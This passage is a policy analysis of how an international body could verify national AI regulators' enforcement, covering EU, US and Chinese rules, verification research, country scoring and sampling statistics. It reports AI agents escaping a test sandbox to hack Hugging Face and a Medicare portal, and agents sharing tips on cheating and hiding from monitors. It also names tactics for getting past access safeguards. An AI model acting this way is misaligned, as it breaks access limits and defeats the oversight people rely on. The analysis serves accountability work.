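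Other reasons for resisting tests are more self-interested. A poor result embarrasses the minister and may cost the country's exporters business. Even a government with a good regulator might hesitate, because testing will put some failures on its record that countries refusing tests won't have. States would find it easier to accept testing if they all began at the same time under the same rules, and if a single failure led to help rather than a penalty.

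Countries might find it more acceptable for their own audit offices to carry out the covert tests, as GAO does, because no foreign official would have to deceive a domestic one. The international body could set the number and type of tests, choose the dates at random and see the full results. But this would work only where the audit office was independent of the government. It would give the least assurance about countries where the regulator was under political pressure, since the audit office might well be under the same pressure.

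## National AI regulators today and proposals to oversee them

The European Union has a single law covering most uses of AI, but its regulators have not yet started on the uses that the law treats as high-risk, so they have made no decisions about those uses that an outside body could re-check. In 2026 the EU postponed the main duties to December 2027 for systems that, for example, rank job applicants, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys.

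### The Commission and national authorities in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It can demand documents from their developers, test the models and impose fines. National authorities supervise most other uses of AI, such as a bank's credit scoring or a school's exam software.

EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities under the AI Act, and many missed the deadline. Article 70 requires these authorities to be independent and have enough money and permanent staff, including people who understand AI, but it sets no minimum number of staff. Every two years, each government must tell the Commission what staff and funds its authorities have and whether it considers them adequate, so it has a say in judging the resources it provides. The Commission passes these reports to a board of member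 states' representatives, which may make recommendations.

The Commission also receives enforcement records that the national authorities write themselves: yearly figures on the fines they impose, and reports on banned practices and what they did about them.

If a national authority restricts an AI system, other member states and the Commission can object, and the Commission then decides whether the restriction was justified. This procedure starts only when an authority acts, so it does little about an authority that fails to act against a company. To address that failure, the Commission would have to bring an infringement case against the member state. The case can go to the EU's Court of Justice and can lead to a financial penalty if the state ignores the judgment. Such cases often take years, and they are easier to prove when a government has named no authority than when its authority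 has staff but repeatedly inspects the wrong companies.

The Commission can propose joint investigations with national authorities, but the Act does not set up a programme for re-inspecting companies those authorities have already passed. EU market surveillance law, which also applies to AI systems, provides for peer reviews, but only among authorities that volunteer. These reviews, like the IAEA's advisory missions, are likely to miss the authorities that most need them.

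### State laws and the White House accord in the United States

The US Congress has not passed a general AI law, but several states have written their own. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and to report serious incidents to the state. Illinois will require audits starting in 2028. California's approach includes a registry of AI auditors.

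These measures produce different kinds of evidence. An incident report covers only failures that the company noticed and recognised as serious. An outside auditor may find problems that the company's managers missed or chose not to mention. A registry shows who is doing the audits, so a state could pick some audits at random and have a second auditor repeat part of the work. Without that step, required audits could be unreliable, as they were in Gujarat, where certified auditors chosen and paid by the plants reported false pollution readings.

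State legislatures, state auditors and the courts can hold a state regulator accountable, but no international body is responsible for comparing enforcement in New York, Illinois and France.

In September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord under which the companies are to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditors could produce useful records, perhaps better than those some regulators keep. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company could dismiss its auditor without breaking any law. Because nobody has the power to punish a company that ignores it, an international body would have no regulator to assess under the accord.

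### China's rules and the Council of Europe's convention

China regulates AI services largely one type at a time. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that brings together governments and technology companies, lists separate Chinese rules on generative AI, the labelling of AI-generated content, human-like interaction and AI agents in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). Agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human help. The rules on human-like services, such as companion chatbots, took effect in July 2026.

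The Cyberspace Administration of China issues AI rules with other ministries, and its provincial offices do much of the day-to-day work. Under the 2023 rules on generative AI, companies whose public services could influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The authorities publish lists of services that have completed this process. An outsider could sample services from these lists, but would miss any that never filed. The central office can correct a lax provincial one, but no foreign body has a right to see either's case files.

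The only treaty in this group is the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The convention opened for signature in September 2024 and requires each party to have an effective mechanism for overseeing compliance, with the independence, powers and resources to do the job. Each party must also give the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of the member governments, a report on what it has done. The first report is due within two years of joining, and others follow periodically. The Conference can discuss the reports and recommend how to apply the treaty.

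The convention therefore resembles the reporting side of Resolution 1540, except that its parties chose to join. It does not provide for inspectors, and the governments that review the reports also write them, so they have the same reason to be lenient as other peer reviewers.

The table compares the records that each arrangement should produce with what an international body could use without special permission.

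| Arrangement | Records it should produce | What an international body could use |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Developers' technical documents, test results, Commission decisions | Published decisions |
| EU, most other uses | Case files, fines, reports on staff and funds | Published fines and decisions |
| New York | Safety plans and incident reports | Published safety plans |
| Illinois | Audit reports from 2028 | Nothing yet |
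| California | A registry of auditors | Names of auditors |
| White House accord | Reports by companies' external auditors | Whatever the companies release |
| China | Security assessments and algorithm filings | Public lists of filed services |
| Council of Europe | Governments' reports on implementation | The reports, if it can obtain them |

The case files would be the most informative, because they should include companies that the regulator investigated and cleared. An international body would need each government's consent to see the files.

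### What papers on AI verification say about regulators

In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed a scheme for certifying whole jurisdictions. To enforce it, participating countries would refuse imports that contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions or rely on it anywhere in the supply chain. Research on verifying AI agreements would give the certifier limited help, because most of it has concentrated on chips, data centres and training runs.

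*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ways to detect unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training. It lists ten methods, including satellite images, customs records, tracking the location of chips and inspections of AI developers. It also describes how a state might evade several of them, for example by hiding a data centre underground or placing one inside a power plant to disguise its electricity use. The paper leaves for later research what powers an international institution should have and how that institution should handle violations.

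The assumed adversary explains some of this neglect. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that governments play a major role in AI development and that the party trying to cheat is a well-resourced state. A national regulator would then belong to the state under suspicion, so its assurances would be weak evidence. They say that many of their mechanisms would also work for domestic rules on companies, and they recommend a separate analysis of domestic regulation and less capable adversaries. That analysis would be closer to the ordinary case of an honest but overstretched regulator.

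One of Scher and Thiergart's examples could still help an international body check a national authority's claim that it tested a model and found it safe. They discuss how another country could confirm that the tested model is the one the company has deployed, using a protected area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. The international body could then repeat the test without obtaining the model. It would learn whether the authority had reported this test correctly, but not whether the authority had failed to test other models. Today's chips may also be too easy for a capable state to tamper with, and repeating a flawed test would not show that the model is safe.

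*Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers the technical procedures for checking compliance but leaves open which organisations should carry them out. The party proving compliance may be a company, or a government that controls the companies on its territory. The checker may be another government or a third party. A national regulator could fill either role, by inspecting companies or by proving compliance to an international body.

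The same paper considers the shortcut of testing AI products that are open to the public. An international body could do this without asking the regulator for anything, but it would miss systems that a company or government uses privately, and a dishonest company might recognise the tester and behave better than usual. The test would also not show why a model failed, such as whether its safeguards were poor from the start or someone removed them later. A regulator could reasonably say that the failure was the company's fault rather than its own.

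Whistleblower programmes need less new technology than most of these methods. The paper proposes them for people who work on large AI projects, and an international body could extend them to the regulator's own staff. An inspector whose manager told her to drop a case may be the only person outside the company who knows about it. However, her government would have to let her speak to a foreign organisation, and governments that have something to hide would be unlikely to agree.

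In the April 2026 study of hardware controls, Ansari gives national regulators a larger role. Domestic regulation is the first of three layers, the second is agreements between pairs of states, and the third is a treaty with its own inspectors. Most of the tools for the first layer already exist, such as cloud companies' billing records and checks on customers' identities. But the EU, US and UK regimes that the study examined all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, and none had an independent technical way to verify them. An international body that checked those regulators' files would often be relying on figures that the companies had reported themselves.

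### Enforcement at home and verification abroad

Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy, *Beyond Training*, comes closer to rules on use because it covers AI systems after training. Ansari rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or controlling such systems by how useful they would be to different kinds of authority. A mechanism counts as a "lever" if it is central to what that authority can do.

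Seven of the twenty mechanisms are levers for a domestic regulator, and five of those seven are enforcement tools. They include licensing each deployment, filtering a model's output, limiting how fast customers can use it, and switching it off. A regulator can write these into law and punish companies that do not comply. None of the seven verification mechanisms is a lever for a domestic regulator.

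A group of countries has five levers, three of which are verification mechanisms. The first produces evidence of which system ran inside protected hardware. The second attaches a cryptographic signature to each action an AI agent takes through other software. The third reports the results of a model's capability tests in a form others can check. A single regulator gains little from such evidence if it has to verify everything alone, but countries that agree on a common verifying authority can accept evidence from one another.

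This division partly results from the choice of categories, since enforcement tools were likely to rate lower for a treaty body, which cannot license or punish a company. The evidence also concerns AI systems and the companies that run them, so it does not directly measure a regulator's performance. It could help indirectly, because an international body could itself check the signature on an agent's log instead of trusting the regulator's copy. A valid signature would show that nobody had altered the log since signing, but not that the company had handed over every log.

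Some logs will not last until an annual visit. Ansari notes that Google's cloud platform requires 60-day logging of prompts and responses for certain advanced models, including some from other developers. If a regulator did not copy the relevant entries in time, a reviewer who came a year later might have only the regulator's summary of the case.

The ratings call for some caution. A second rater reassessed the technical readiness of seven of the twenty mechanisms and gave five of them the same rating, but did not check the judgements about which authority could use them. Ansari also finds that none of the mechanisms is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the AI itself. The domestic mechanisms work on cooperative companies inside the country, and a company that wants to avoid them may be able to run its model abroad.

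The closest precedent in the taxonomy for overseeing national AI regulators is the international system against money laundering. It relies on banks to check customers and report suspicious transactions, and governments assess one another's systems through mutual evaluations. According to Ansari, the system has grown over thirty years to cover more than 200 jurisdictions, and it can handle money moving across borders only because of these international arrangements. In the hardware study, Ansari cites a suggestion that similar peer review could align domestic AI rules without a formal treaty. An important difference from banking is that a person can run a downloaded AI model on a private computer without going through any company that could report it.

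### Scoring 24 countries on public evidence

The World Internet Conference assessment is the most detailed comparison of national arrangements so far. Researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each of 24 countries, including the United States, China, India, Brazil, Germany and Ethiopia, using primary sources such as legislation, official announcements and membership lists. Laws and institutions counted only if they existed by 31 August 2026, and actions such as penalties or emergency exercises counted only if they took place between January 2024 and that date.

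The questions belong to 22 indicators, and for each indicator a country receives a tier from S, the highest, down to D. The researchers do not add up the yes answers. They check the conditions for tier S, then for tier A, and so on, and give the country the first tier whose conditions it meets. These are the conditions for the indicator on laws and policies:

| Tier | What the country needs |
|---|---|
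| S | A binding AI law across sectors, duties for general-purpose models, rules on AI-generated content, a national strategy, an ethics code, and a penalty, ban or similar decision on a specific product |
| A | At least one AI-specific rule or bill, and a decision, investigation or regulatory meeting about a specific product |
| B | At least one AI-specific rule or bill |
| C | A national strategy and an ethics code |
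| D | Less than that |

Suppose one country has everything on the list for tier S except a decision about a specific product, and has never investigated a product either. It has five yes answers but falls in tier B. A second country has only a bill before parliament and a record of one meeting between a regulator and a company about its chatbot. It falls in tier A with two yes answers, although a count of laws would put the first country well ahead.

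This is an improvement on the OPCW's seven initial measures and the 1540 matrix, which mostly record that a law exists. A government cannot reach the top two tiers on laws and policies just by copying another country's statute. But the bar can still be low, since one meeting in 32 months is enough to count as action in this example. A regulator could therefore reach a better tier by meeting a company once and publishing a notice about it.

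The results suggest that countries have made more progress on setting standards and taking part in international bodies than on handling actual cases. Sixteen of the 24 countries reached tier S or A for standards and 14 for international participation, but only six did for incident reporting and five for controls on deployment. Tier A for incident reporting requires an official channel, a legal duty to report and a published record of at least one incident that officials received or handled. For controls on deployment, the authorities must have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system at least once.

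Six countries also reached the top two tiers for registering and auditing AI systems. These tiers require a registration scheme, a register that the public can search, and a record of inspections. This may be the most useful of the 22 indicators for an international body, which could sample systems from the register and re-check past inspection decisions. In most of the 24 countries, the body would first have to build at least part of this system.

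The indicator closest to covering oversight of the enforcers is whether an audit or oversight body has published a report on the government's governance or use of AI, and whether officials acted on its recommendations. Seven countries reached tier S or A, but a country can reach tier A without such a report if, for example, it has a permanent governance body, rules on the government's own use of AI and a training programme for civil servants. None of the 130 questions covers whether a second inspector has repeated a regulator's work and reached the same conclusion.

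A "no" in the assessment means that the researchers found no evidence, so an active regulator that publishes little can look the same as an idle one. A blank in the 1540 matrix is ambiguous in the same way. The researchers also credit France, Germany and Italy with EU regulations that apply directly to all three. On questions about those regulations, the three will get the same answers even if one country's authority is far weaker than the others'.

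Some readers may also be wary of the list of contributors. The project has co-leaders in Beijing and Cambridge, and its contributors include people from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, which are subject to the rules of one of the countries assessed. But the criteria are public and the sources are supposed to be primary, so a sceptic could repeat the exercise and compare the answers, which isn't possible with an expert's overall impression of a country.

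The World Internet Conference does not combine the tiers into a score or ranking for each country, and it says readers should not treat the assessment as a judgement of any country's capacity to govern AI. This probably made the assessment easier to publish. A body that certified jurisdictions would have to make that judgement and defend it to a government whose exports depended on the result.

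## Applying the same checks to AI use obligations

An international body that certified national AI regulators would have to test them against specific rules. A hypothetical treaty, for example, might require each state to make AI providers restrict advanced cyber functions, such as finding and exploiting flaws in other people's software, to users the provider has vetted. It might also require states to make providers report serious incidents to the national regulator within 72 hours.

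Both parts are plausible. OpenAI has a trusted-access programme for security teams that want to use its models' cyber capabilities (OpenAI, 2026), and Australia began considering compulsory incident reports after one of OpenAI's agents broke into a government website. Under a treaty, however, each state would owe the obligation to the others, so somebody would have to check whether each state's regulator enforced it.

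### The law and the matrix

A reviewer would start with the text of each state's law. It has to specify what vetting involves, which incidents are serious, and whether the 72 hours start at the incident, at the first alarm or when the company understands what happened. It also has to let the regulator demand a provider's logs of what users asked for and what the system did, and penalize a provider that refuses.

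Australia had no such law in 2026. The agent obtained private files without breaking any current law, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, and the federal police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the recommendation that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review created no duty and set no start date. A careful reviewer would therefore have recorded that Australia had no reporting rule that month, even though the announcements sounded firm.

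The reviewer could enter the results in a matrix like the one for Resolution 1540, with a column for what the regulator has actually done. An imaginary country's entries might look like this:

| Element | National law | Evidence of enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Providers restrict advanced cyber functions | X | One fine last year |
| Standard for vetting users | ? | Blank |
| Definition of a serious incident | X | Blank |
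| Report within 72 hours | X | Seven reports received |
| Regulator's power to demand logs | X | Never used |
| Companies' internal testing | Blank | Blank |

The international body could use the matrix to decide what to ask about next. For example, the seven reports could cover every serious incident in the country or only a tenth of them. If the regulator has never used its power to demand logs, that suggests it accepts whatever providers tell it. The last row matters because a company that tests its own unreleased model has no outside user to vet, and a law written with customers in mind may not cover that testing.

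### Re-checking closed cases

Suppose the regulator closed 300 cases last year about vetting and incidents. The international body picks 60 at random and has its own experts judge them again. If the experts agree with every decision, the rule of three puts the regulator's rate of wrong decisions below about 5%.

The experts can only do this if the evidence still exists. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and that Google's standard period is 90 days. Some OpenAI customers can arrange for the company to retain none of their content. The treaty could prevent much of this loss by requiring providers to preserve the relevant logs, perhaps for two years, whenever the regulator opens a case.

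A sample of closed cases also covers only the matters the regulator chose to look into. If the regulator never opened a file on a provider that sells hacking tools to any paying customer, no sample of the regulator's files will reveal the omission.

### Test accounts opened by the international body

The international body can test the access rule more directly by opening accounts and trying to use the restricted functions. Suppose it makes 100 attempts from accounts that no provider has vetted, and four succeed. For each attempt, it randomly chooses a provider, a task from a list of advanced cyber tasks, and a method of persuasion, such as a false job title or a request split into innocent-looking pieces. The tasks target the body's own computers, so nobody else is at risk.

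The best estimate of the failure rate is 4%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 10%. If the true rate were 1.1%, four or more attempts would get through only about 2.5% of the time. If it were 9.9%, four or fewer would be equally unlikely. The body can therefore say with some confidence that the restriction usually works and sometimes fails, but not whether this country does better than a neighbour where seven out of 100 attempts got through.

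A 4% failure rate may be low for casual users but high for determined ones, because someone who makes 50 independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A good provider would notice a run of similar requests and close the accounts, so the testers should make some repeated attempts as well as single ones.

These figures measure the providers' controls and are weaker evidence about the regulator, because careful companies might do well under an idle regulator, and a diligent regulator may already be pursuing the company that failed. The pattern of failures across providers helps a little. Suppose the international body made ten attempts at each of ten providers, and all four successes came at the same one. That provider's failure rate is then somewhere between 12% and 74%, while the 90 unsuccessful attempts at the other nine put their average below about 3%. If the regulator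 inspected the failing provider in March and passed it, the international body can question that specific decision.

The testing body could learn more by withholding the result for three months to see whether the regulator finds the weakness alone. It could then report the weakness and test again later. A regulator that misses the weakness but fixes it promptly once told needs better inspectors, whereas one that receives the details and does nothing may be protecting the company. Criminals could use the weakness during the delay, so waiting would be hard to justify for the most dangerous functions.

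The body should also test whether vetted users get the access they need, because a provider could pass every test for unvetted users by refusing everyone. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company, which hosts AI models and datasets, tried to use commercial AI models to analyse an attack on its servers. The models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker.

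Test accounts would not have reached the unreleased model behind much of the attack, because the public could not sign up for it.

### Matching reports of the Hugging Face attack

Incident reports can work as mirror data if the AI provider and the victim both report the same event. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems. It had reported the break-in to law enforcement but did not know who had run the agents or which model they used.

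The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing its models' hacking ability with certain safeguards switched off. They broke out of the test environment to look for the answers. According to OpenAI's technical report, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, and announced this the next day.

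A set of stolen passwords and access keys connected the two events. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the companies were already in contact on 16 July but had not seen the link. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some keys it had found in its investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. A regulator could easily fail to connect one report of "an attack by unknown agents" with another of "unexpected behaviour during a test". It would be much more likely to connect them if both reports had to list the times, network addresses and keys involved.

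A 72-hour reporting deadline running from 20 July would have made no difference, because OpenAI went public within a day. But a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. If the deadline had run from that date, OpenAI would have had to report by 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and a regulator that already had the report might have asked it to wait. The rule might not have covered the 5 July alert, depending on how it defined a serious incident, because the damage responders had found was inside OpenAI's own network.

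Both companies are based in the United States, so under the hypothetical obligation one regulator would have received both reports. Other countries would have had to trust that regulator to compare them. An international body could later check what the regulator did with Hugging Face's report between 16 and 20 July, when it had no matching report from a provider. A diligent regulator would have asked every large AI company whether its agents had any contact with Hugging Face's systems that weekend.

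### Matching reports of the Medicare break-in

The other event crossed a border. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved non-public files as well as public ones, although OpenAI found no evidence that it reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of past agent activity. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff there saw the email almost 36 hours after it was sent, and the prime minister's office heard of the breach after nine days.

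If OpenAI had been required to report the incident to both the American and the Australian regulator within 72 hours of recording it, both would have had a report by 15 August, almost four weeks before the email. If only the American regulator had received one, this would have shown that the company had told only one government and that the American regulator had not passed the information on.

A duty to report to both states would not have exposed the break-in any sooner. Both reports would have repeated one company's account, and Australia had no record of its own to compare with them. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). If OpenAI had never reviewed its old records, both regulators' files would have been empty,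 and comparing them would not have revealed the break-in.

To catch late reporting, an international body would need the provider's internal incident log. In this case, the log would have shown an entry by 12 August, and the government's inbox would have shown an email dated 10 September. Inspectors could compare the two dates for a random sample of incidents and check whether the regulator had noticed the late reports. The body could also send practice reports to each country's contact point and time the response. In September, the email went unread for half the time the invented rule would give a provider to send it.

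People outside a company sometimes have another record of what its AI did. Independent researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a little-used German programming site (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's agents had used it for about two months to exchange tips on cheating and on hiding from human monitors. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, the company discussed the matter publicly only after Reuters reported on it. An international body that collected reports from website owners and researchers would depend less on what companies chose to disclose.

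With enough reports from both sides, the body could use the method for two inspectors to estimate how many incidents neither side had reported. If providers report 20 incidents, victims report 15 and six appear on both lists, the estimated total is 50, of which 21 are on neither list. The estimate would be rough because victims often cannot tell whether an AI agent or a person attacked them, and it would be too low if some break-ins are hard for everyone to notice. The number of reports alone would be an even worse guide to enforcement. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins by their own models in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, perhaps only because companies had started looking harder.

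### Nothing to weigh and no list of users

AI use has no conserved quantity that must balance, as plutonium must in a nuclear plant. In the hardware study, Ansari gives three reasons computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms: outsiders can detect large training runs, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and engineers can count the calculations. But a single request to break into a computer may take a few seconds on a machine that is also serving thousands of other customers.

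AI providers already keep accounts of a kind, because they charge by the token, a small piece of text that the model reads or writes, and so count the tokens in every request. If customers paid for 40 billion tokens on a cyber-capable model last year and the logs that the regulator received cover only 36 billion, a tenth of the use is missing from the logs. Customers' invoices could provide a second record of the total. This check would show whether the logs covered all paid use, but not whether the use was legal. It would also miss a provider's own internal use, for which nobody receives an invoice. Regulators of pollution and food hygiene also lack a conserved quantity to measure, so they rely on sampling, and a random sample of AI use can support the same sort of estimate.

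Openly released models pose a harder problem, because no provider vets or keeps a list of the people who download them. Ansari adds that fine-tuning, a short round of further training, can remove the safeguards built into the model. Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to monitor a deployed model because doing so requires knowing about every running copy. One approach they find promising is to keep the model inside a secure data centre and watch the centre closely, which is impossible after an open release.

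A treaty could instead apply the rule to the decision to release a model. Releases are public, so an international body could download each new model, test its cyber abilities and ask the national regulator why it had allowed the release. The body would need nobody's permission, which makes this check easier than most checks on private services. However, the test may come after thousands of people have copied the model. A strict rule would also have taken away GLM-5.2, the openly released model that Hugging Face fell back on to finish its analysis on its own machines.

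### Governments, definitions, secrecy and speed

The state itself may be the user. An intelligence agency that wants advanced cyber functions can have itself vetted, build its own model, or tell the regulator to ignore a contractor. A regulator has little power over the rest of its government, and an international body that works through the regulator has the same limit. Resolution 1540 suggests a partial answer, because it concerns non-state actors and does not restrict the major powers' own weapons. The hypothetical obligation could likewise openly exempt government use and still make hacking harder for criminals. The exemption would need limits. Otherwise, a ministry could declare a favoured gang of hackers to be government contractors. For very large government projects, states could instead use methods that track computing power, but hacking a hospital may take too little computing power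 for those methods to detect.

People also disagree about what counts as misuse or a serious incident. Albanese called the Medicare break-in "obviously unacceptable", while his deputy, Richard Marles, described its impact as "relatively minor" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). OpenAI has said the industry has no clear standard yet for reporting unintended behaviour by AI systems. If reporting depended on the amount of harm, a regulator could reasonably have decided that the break-in did not need a report, even though it may have been the first known hack of a government website by an AI agent.

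Treaty drafters could avoid some of these arguments by listing events that people can observe. For example, "An agent opened non-public files on someone else's system without permission" covers the Medicare case without requiring anyone to judge how serious it was. The international body could then send every regulator the same 30 invented cases and compare their answers. If most regulators would require a report in 25 of the cases and one would require it in only eight, that regulator is either reading the rule differently or enforcing it weakly, and the reasons it gives should help show which. A list will miss some new kinds of incident, so the parties would have to update it, as the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention did when they added Novichok agents to its schedules.

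Secrecy is a more practical obstacle. Logs contain customers' trade secrets and private conversations, and security teams' logs may describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet. The international body can request the logs of its own test accounts without seeing anyone else's data. Because it already knows what those accounts did, it can check whether the provider recorded every attempt and whether the regulator obtained an accurate copy. For real customers, inspectors could read a sample on the provider's premises with names removed, or watch how the regulator reached its decision while only the regulator read the contents. Both methods give weaker evidence than full access, and a provider that could identify the test accounts might keep perfect logs for those alone.

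Finally, AI models change much faster than international bodies work. The 1540 Committee has carried out a comprehensive review about once every six years, while a provider may replace a model or change its safeguards several times a year. Even a yearly review would describe products no longer in use by the time it came out. Attackers have also sped up. HeadTopics reports that Australia's home affairs minister said the gap between the discovery of a software flaw and its exploitation had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours.

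The international body could spread its tests over the year and add some after each major release. But if it divides 100 attempts into about eight a month, a month with no failures is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 31%. It would need more tests for the same precision, which automated test accounts could make affordable. It could also judge the regulator on something that changes more slowly, such as how many days it takes to retest a provider after a new model comes out. A regulator that consistently retests within a week is probably more effective than one that waits for its annual inspection round, whichever models are on the market.

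### Whether a treaty should include rules nobody can verify

Some governments may conclude that rules on AI use should stay with national regulators and out of treaties. A national government can do things that no international body could. In June 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the White House banned Anthropic from releasing its AI models to non-US citizens and later told OpenAI to pause the release of more powerful models. Australia plans a regulator that can penalise developers and evaluate their models independently. National officials can order a company to preserve its logs, read private records under domestic law, and change a rule within weeks when a new model makes it obsolete. Courts and voters can restrain them. A country also gets much of the benefit of its rules whatever other countries do, since it can require vetting from every company that serves its market.

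On this view, the system works better without foreign oversight, which adds risk and delay. Companies may share less with a regulator if they expect foreign inspectors to read its files. Companies seem fairly willing to cooperate at present. *Inteligența artificială a accesat fără autorizație un sistem guvernamental*, a Romanian news report, says that OpenAI and Anthropic both told Australia's parliament they supported mandatory incident reporting.

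Opponents of unverifiable promises worry that other countries will act on them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a state that limits its own AI while others cheat may put itself at a strategic disadvantage. Suppose 20 countries accept the invented obligation, and one of them quietly tells its regulator not to enforce it against a favoured company. The other 19 may believe the promise and share technology with that country, lift export controls or spend less on defence. They could end up worse off than with no treaty, because they would otherwise have stayed cautious. Iraq's clean inspection record before 1991 gave other governments similar false assurance.

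Both arguments can be right, because the first is about who should enforce the rules and the second is about how much other countries should rely on that enforcement. A treaty could require every state to regulate advanced cyber functions and to publish what its regulator does, without certifying that anyone is safe. The lack of certification would matter little if states wanted the rule for their own protection. Laws against biological weapons became more common after Resolution 1540, even though it never had inspectors. But a state that gives something up in return, such as a limit on chip exports, needs evidence that the other side's regulator does its job.

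It is uncertain whether governments would respect that distinction. A minister who has just signed a treaty has an incentive to present it as protection, and the public may not notice that nobody checks compliance. That is a reason for the treaty to state which obligations an outside body verifies and which depend on each state's promise to comply.

### Which use obligations an outsider could check

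UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* lists six duties that Australia is considering for AI companies. They include publishing safety frameworks, allowing independent assessments of models, promptly notifying the government about incidents, managing serious risks, and maintaining safety controls throughout development and use. The table ranks these five and other possible obligations by how well an international body could check their enforcement, from best to worst.

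| Obligation | How to check the regulator's enforcement | What the check would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Look for missing or empty frameworks and see whether the regulator acted | Whether the company follows its framework |
| Keep unvetted users of public services away from certain functions | Open test accounts | Private services and internal use |
| Keep models with certain functions from open release | Download and test new models | Leaked copies, and harm done before the test |
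| Allow independent assessments | Repeat a random sample of assessments | Models the company did not declare |
| Vet users properly | Re-check a random sample of user files | Users missing from the files |
| Report serious incidents promptly | Compare reports with victims' records and providers' internal logs | Incidents nobody noticed |
| Manage risks and maintain controls during development | Visit companies, interview staff and protect whistleblowers | Much of what happens between visits |
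| Stop vetted users from misusing what they may access | Re-check the regulator's decisions | Cases where experts disagree, and use that left no log |
| Limit the government's own use | Rely on whistleblowers and foreign intelligence | Nearly everything a loyal staff keeps secret |

For the first three obligations, an outsider can gather evidence without asking the regulator or the company for anything. For the later ones, the international body needs files, then access to buildings and people, and for the last it needs an insider to come forward. Some of this order could change. For example, late reports would be much easier to find if providers had to keep their logs for two years and report incidents on a common form.

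The hypothetical obligation covers several rows of the table, so a single verdict on it would mislead. A regulator might be rated well for keeping strangers away from hacking tools, while nobody could say how many incidents it never heard about. The duties that are easiest to check are also not necessarily the most important. For example, both break-ins came from agents that OpenAI was running internally, which test accounts could not have reached.
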